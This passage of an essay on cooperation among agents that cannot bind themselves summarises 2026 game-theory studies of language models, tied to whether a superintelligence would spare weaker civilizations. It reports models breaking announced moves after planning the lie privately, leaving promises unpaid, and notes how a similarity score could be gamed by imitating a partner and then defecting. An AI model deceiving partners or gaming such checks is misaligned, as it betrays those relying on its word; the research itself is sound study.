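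Pei proves that players who can erase new entries from their records will almost never cooperate in games like the prisoner's dilemma if they live long enough. A player can always keep its current record by erasing whatever comes next, so its prospects never get worse. It will cooperate only when doing so improves its prospects substantially, which can happen only a limited number of times. Once its record is as good as it can get, it has no reason to cooperate again, and a long-lived player can spend most of its life in that position.

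Players with a moderate lifespan can do a little better in some games. In one of Pei's equilibria, players who have never cooperated ("juniors") cooperate with those who have done so at least once ("seniors"), while seniors cheat everyone. This equilibrium fails when lives are long, because there are then too many seniors for it to be worth becoming one. A superintelligence might last for millions of years and meet many weaker species. Unless others can tell that its record is complete, a long life makes its reputation less useful as a guarantee.

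### Everybody taking is also stable

Even with perfect records, the chain has another equilibrium in which every civilization takes. If C expects D to take from it whatever C does, C loses 1 by sparing B and gains nothing in return. This equilibrium is also subgame-perfect, for any value of *p*.

Agents do not always settle on the equilibrium that is better for nearly all of them. Civilizations that have never met can't agree to switch, and one that starts sparing others while its successors still take ends up worse off. With *p* = 0.9, a civilization gains from sparing others only if more than 56% of stronger civilizations follow the rule, the same threshold as for agents that could not tell who was bound. The rule sustains itself once most civilizations expect others to follow it, but something else has to create that expectation.

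### Testing the substitutes on language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several substitutes for binding by having language models play four games. In each game, all the players do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone acts selfishly.

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0.
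- **Public goods.** Three players each decide whether to put 1 unit into a pool, which grows by half before the three share it equally. Each contributor gets back only half of its own unit.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns $2 more than the lower price and the other earns $2 less than it. Both would like to meet at $5, but each has a reason to undercut the other, all the way down to $2.
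- **Trust.** One player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Stronger models have since overtaken all of them. Tewolde and colleagues instructed each player to maximize its own points and ran every combination of players three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total.

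Under repetition, the same players kept meeting, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and saw what had happened in the last three rounds. Under reputation, each player got a new partner every round and saw that partner's recent record. A fuller version also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners. Under mediation, players could let a program decide for them, by a rule everyone could read. Under contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on each player's actions. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use, and any model could decline the winning proposal.

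In the table, 0% is the payoff when everybody defects and 100% is the payoff when everybody cooperates fully.

| Mechanism | Average across all models | After selection for high scorers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
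| Contract | 80% | 100% |

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that scored well became more common. With no mechanism, GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated often, died out. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the models that cooperated sensibly scored best and came to dominate the population.

Repetition can sustain cooperation between agents that cannot bind themselves. Suppose that in each round of a prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 3. If there is always an 80% chance of another round, the game lasts five rounds on average, so two players who always cooperate can expect 10 each. A player who cheats from the start against a partner who never forgives gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 7. With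 these payoffs, cooperation can survive if the chance of another round is at least one half and the players don't know which round will be the last.

The reputation results are discouraging for the chain, where a civilization also never meets the same stronger one twice. Tewolde and colleagues prove that reputation can support full cooperation under Sugden's standing rule, which requires the fuller records, but the models did worse with those records than with the simpler ones. They even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record. With the simpler records, the models gained 67% of what was possible in the trust game but only 4% in the traveller's dilemma.

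Nobody gave the models the standing rule, and they would have had to arrive at it separately, so this doesn't show that the rule fails when agents follow it. People seem to find it hard too. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment in which simple scoring described human behaviour better than standing did. But minds in different galaxies would also have to arrive at the rule separately, and six models trained on much the same human writing mostly did not.

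### Commitment supplied from outside

The two most successful mechanisms work because the experimenters' software binds the players. Suppose a model proposes a mediator that cooperates for everybody if everybody delegates, but defects for those who delegated if anybody doesn't. Delegating is then safe, because the other player can't delegate, wait for the mediator to cooperate, and then take back his decision. The mediator resembles the programs that Tennenholtz's players submit and can't change.

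Contracts can support cooperation by penalizing defection. In the proof of this, each player who cooperates collects a large payment from every other player. If everyone cooperates, the payments cancel. A player who defects still has to pay those who cooperate, but collects nothing. The software that enforces the contract transfers the points even if the loser no longer agrees, and no player can bribe or overpower it.

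Reputation needs less outside help because later partners punish bad behavior, but someone still has to keep accurate records. In *CoopEval*, the software kept these records, and no model could hide what it had done.

Tewolde and colleagues point out that repetition is the only one of these mechanisms that needs no outside help. It does need a partner that will still be able to punish defection in the next round. An agent strong enough to take everything in one move, like Fearon's gunslinger who shoots first, can treat every meeting with a weaker agent as the last.

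### Promises that nobody enforces

Agents that will meet again can also tell each other what they intend to do. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether models keep to such announcements when nothing forces them to. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others, then chose what to do. It then saw what everyone had announced and done, and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

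In groups made up of a single model, agents broke their announcements between 0% and 98.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes. Llama 4 Maverick broke nearly every announcement in a game where players decide whether to visit a bar that is fun only when it is less than half full. But the same models behaved differently in other games. Where broken announcements were most common, agents had usually described the lie in their private plans beforehand.

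Agents sometimes broke their announcements without hurting anyone. In one game, five diners split the bill equally, which tempted each of them to order the expensive meal. The Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive meal but nearly always ordered the cheap one, which left them all better off than if they had done as they said.

Repetition made some models more honest in some games. When Claude agents played the diners' game, all of them broke their word in the first round, but only 6% did in the second, and between 12% and 28% did in later rounds. GPT-5.2 agents in the same game kept breaking at least 90% of their announcements. In a game where one player has to volunteer or everybody loses, GPT-5.2 became less honest, and its share of broken announcements rose from 10% to more than a third. An agent's good record in one kind of situation is therefore weak evidence of how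 it will behave in another, such as its first meeting with somebody it could destroy.

Mixing models made matters worse. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, so some agents earned more than others from the first round through the tenth.

### What enforcement does for the weaker side

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared promises directly with enforced contracts. In its game, CT-Bench, two copies of the same model cross a board of sixteen squares. A player needs a chip of the right colour to enter a square. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and each also has a few green chips for the start and finish. Reaching the goal is worth 20 points and each leftover chip is worth 5. Each model had instructions to pursue its own score.

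In the main version, players couldn't trade chips immediately. They could only promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, as the farmer promised to pay tomorrow for help today. The share of these promises that went unpaid ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller Qwen model, and averaged 32% across the six models. These figures include some cases in which a player had run out of chips.

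In another version, the players could first negotiate a contract about particular squares. A separate model turned the terms into code, and once both players accepted the code, the game moved the chips automatically. A player who couldn't hand over the chips it owed scored zero. Both players reached the goal in 79% of games, up from 60%.

On half of the boards, one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help. On these boards, the enforced contracts raised the weaker player's reward by 68% on average, with no significant change for the stronger player.

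This is encouraging, but it may be partly due to poor bargaining by the stronger player. About half of the contracts on unequal boards had each player pay for the same number of squares, although one of them could have managed alone. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models did not see how to use their advantage.

Other results support this. In a different type of contract, where the players promised each other points for reaching the goal, stronger players who made a final offer and threatened to walk away gained an average of 7.4 points from the agreed terms. When the GPT-4.1 agents could see each other's positions, the stronger player negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when they couldn't. Enforcement holds the parties to whatever terms they agreed on, and a superintelligence would presumably know how strong it was and how weak the other side was.

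The form of the contract also mattered. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal in 79% of games with contracts in code, 61% with no contract, and 46% with contracts in ordinary language. The models with ordinary-language contracts seem to have assumed that the contract covered everything they needed, so they stopped making the extra deals that would have got them to the goal. Bad enforcement wasn't the cause, since only three of the judge's 1,155 approvals were mistakes.

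The study covered six models in one game, each playing against copies of itself, mostly with one run per board. More importantly for the cooperation argument, the stronger player could refuse to help but could not seize the other's chips. Because the software already protected the weaker player from this, the contracts only had to secure help. A weak civilization would also need something to keep it safe.

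### Similarity instead of a promise

Agents that think alike may be able to cooperate without promises, records or outside enforcement, as Hofstadter argued about a game he ran by sending letters to twenty people.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether language models cooperate for this reason. Nine models played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after reading a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar they were to the other player. With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

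Kundu and colleagues also worked out how similar two players have to be for cooperation to be stable. Let *s* be the chance that if one player changes its choice, the other makes the same change. If both plan to defect, each will get 1. A player that switches to cooperating gets 2 if the other switches too and 0 otherwise, or 2*s* on average, which is better than 1 when *s* is above one half. If both plan to cooperate, each will get 2. A player that switches to defecting gets 1 if the other switches too and 3 otherwise, or 3 − 2*s* on average, which is worse than 2 when *s* is above one half. So mutual cooperation is stable and mutual defection is unstable whenever *s* is above one half.

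Six of the nine models behaved roughly in this way, though more cautiously. They always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated once the score reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, on the grounds that its choice couldn't affect the other player's. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level.

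The models paid little attention to where the score came from. When the prompt explained that it came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses, only two of the five models in that test recognised it as noise, and even those two sometimes cooperated when the random score was 100%. Gemini and Claude responded to random scores much as they did to meaningful ones. (People can be just as easily swayed. In a 2004 study that Kundu and colleagues cite, they were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.)

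The players gained about 72% of what full cooperation would have brought when similarity scores were computed from the models' real answers to moral dilemmas or personality tests, slightly more than with mediators in *CoopEval*. They gained almost nothing when the scores came from a very hard academic exam, on which the models' answers differed widely. When the models instead judged how similar they were by reading each other's answers or reasoning, the gain ranged from 40% to 80%, and they tended to rate themselves as very similar.

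Similarity can thus replace binding among agents of the same kind, but an agent that knew which test would produce the similarity score could easily abuse it by imitating its partner's answers and then defecting. The score would have to measure how the agent makes the decision at hand, and these models mostly didn't check whether it did.

An agent deciding whether to spare a weaker one would need a score for its own similarity to the stronger agents that may later decide whether to spare it, but it has never met them and can't test them.
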